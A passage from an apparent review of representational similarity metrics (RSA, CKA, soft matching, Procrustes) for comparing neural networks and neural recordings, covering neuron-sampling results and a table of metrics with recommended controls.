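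Bertram and colleagues did not compare their measure with any metric that matches individual units, such as soft matching, which might also have detected the change. Unlike unit matching, their measure compares only the arrangement of the units, so two networks with ten tight clusters each could get a high score even if one network's clusters responded to digits and the other's to types of pen stroke.

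They also examined recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. With a good selection method, about 5% of the neurons were enough to bring most scores close to the maximum. RSA and CKA stayed high even for randomly chosen neurons. Samples concentrated in a few groups of similarly tuned neurons did nearly as well as samples spread across the whole population.

This is compatible with the 1/√K formula, which gives very low scores for samples from one patch, because the formula assumes that patches share no information and the concentrated samples still came from several groups. Real recordings probably fall between the two cases. One measure did detect the difference. For visual cortex neurons responding to striped patterns, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.20.

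Bertram and colleagues found the same pattern in a vision transformer, treating each token-coordinate pair as a separate neuron. They make no claim about how such models organise their units. If those coordinates come from the residual stream, whose axes are only weakly privileged, the arrangement of units would be harder to interpret than in a convnet.

### Choosing a metric

Yamins and Nayebi suggest that researchers should stop searching for a single right metric, because their theorems imply that weak and strong alignment coincide for minimal networks on hard tasks. Until someone measures how close real networks are to minimal, though, the choice of metric still affects the result. The table lists metrics for common questions, along with the controls that rule out the most likely errors.

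| Question | Suitable metric | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear readout extract the same information from both layers? | Ridge regression, with a separate score for each direction | Held-out stimuli; an untrained network for comparison |
| Do the layers have the same geometry? | Procrustes or CKA for overall geometry; shared nearest neighbours for local structure | Shuffled stimuli, with any search over layers repeated; checks for copied, rescaled or idle units; even sampling of neurons |
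| Do the layers have the same units? | Soft matching, or correlations between matched units | Random rotations of one layer; held-out stimuli; separate scores for each unit |
| Do the networks compute the same function? | Direct comparison of their outputs for each input | Unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones; repeated training runs to show normal variation |
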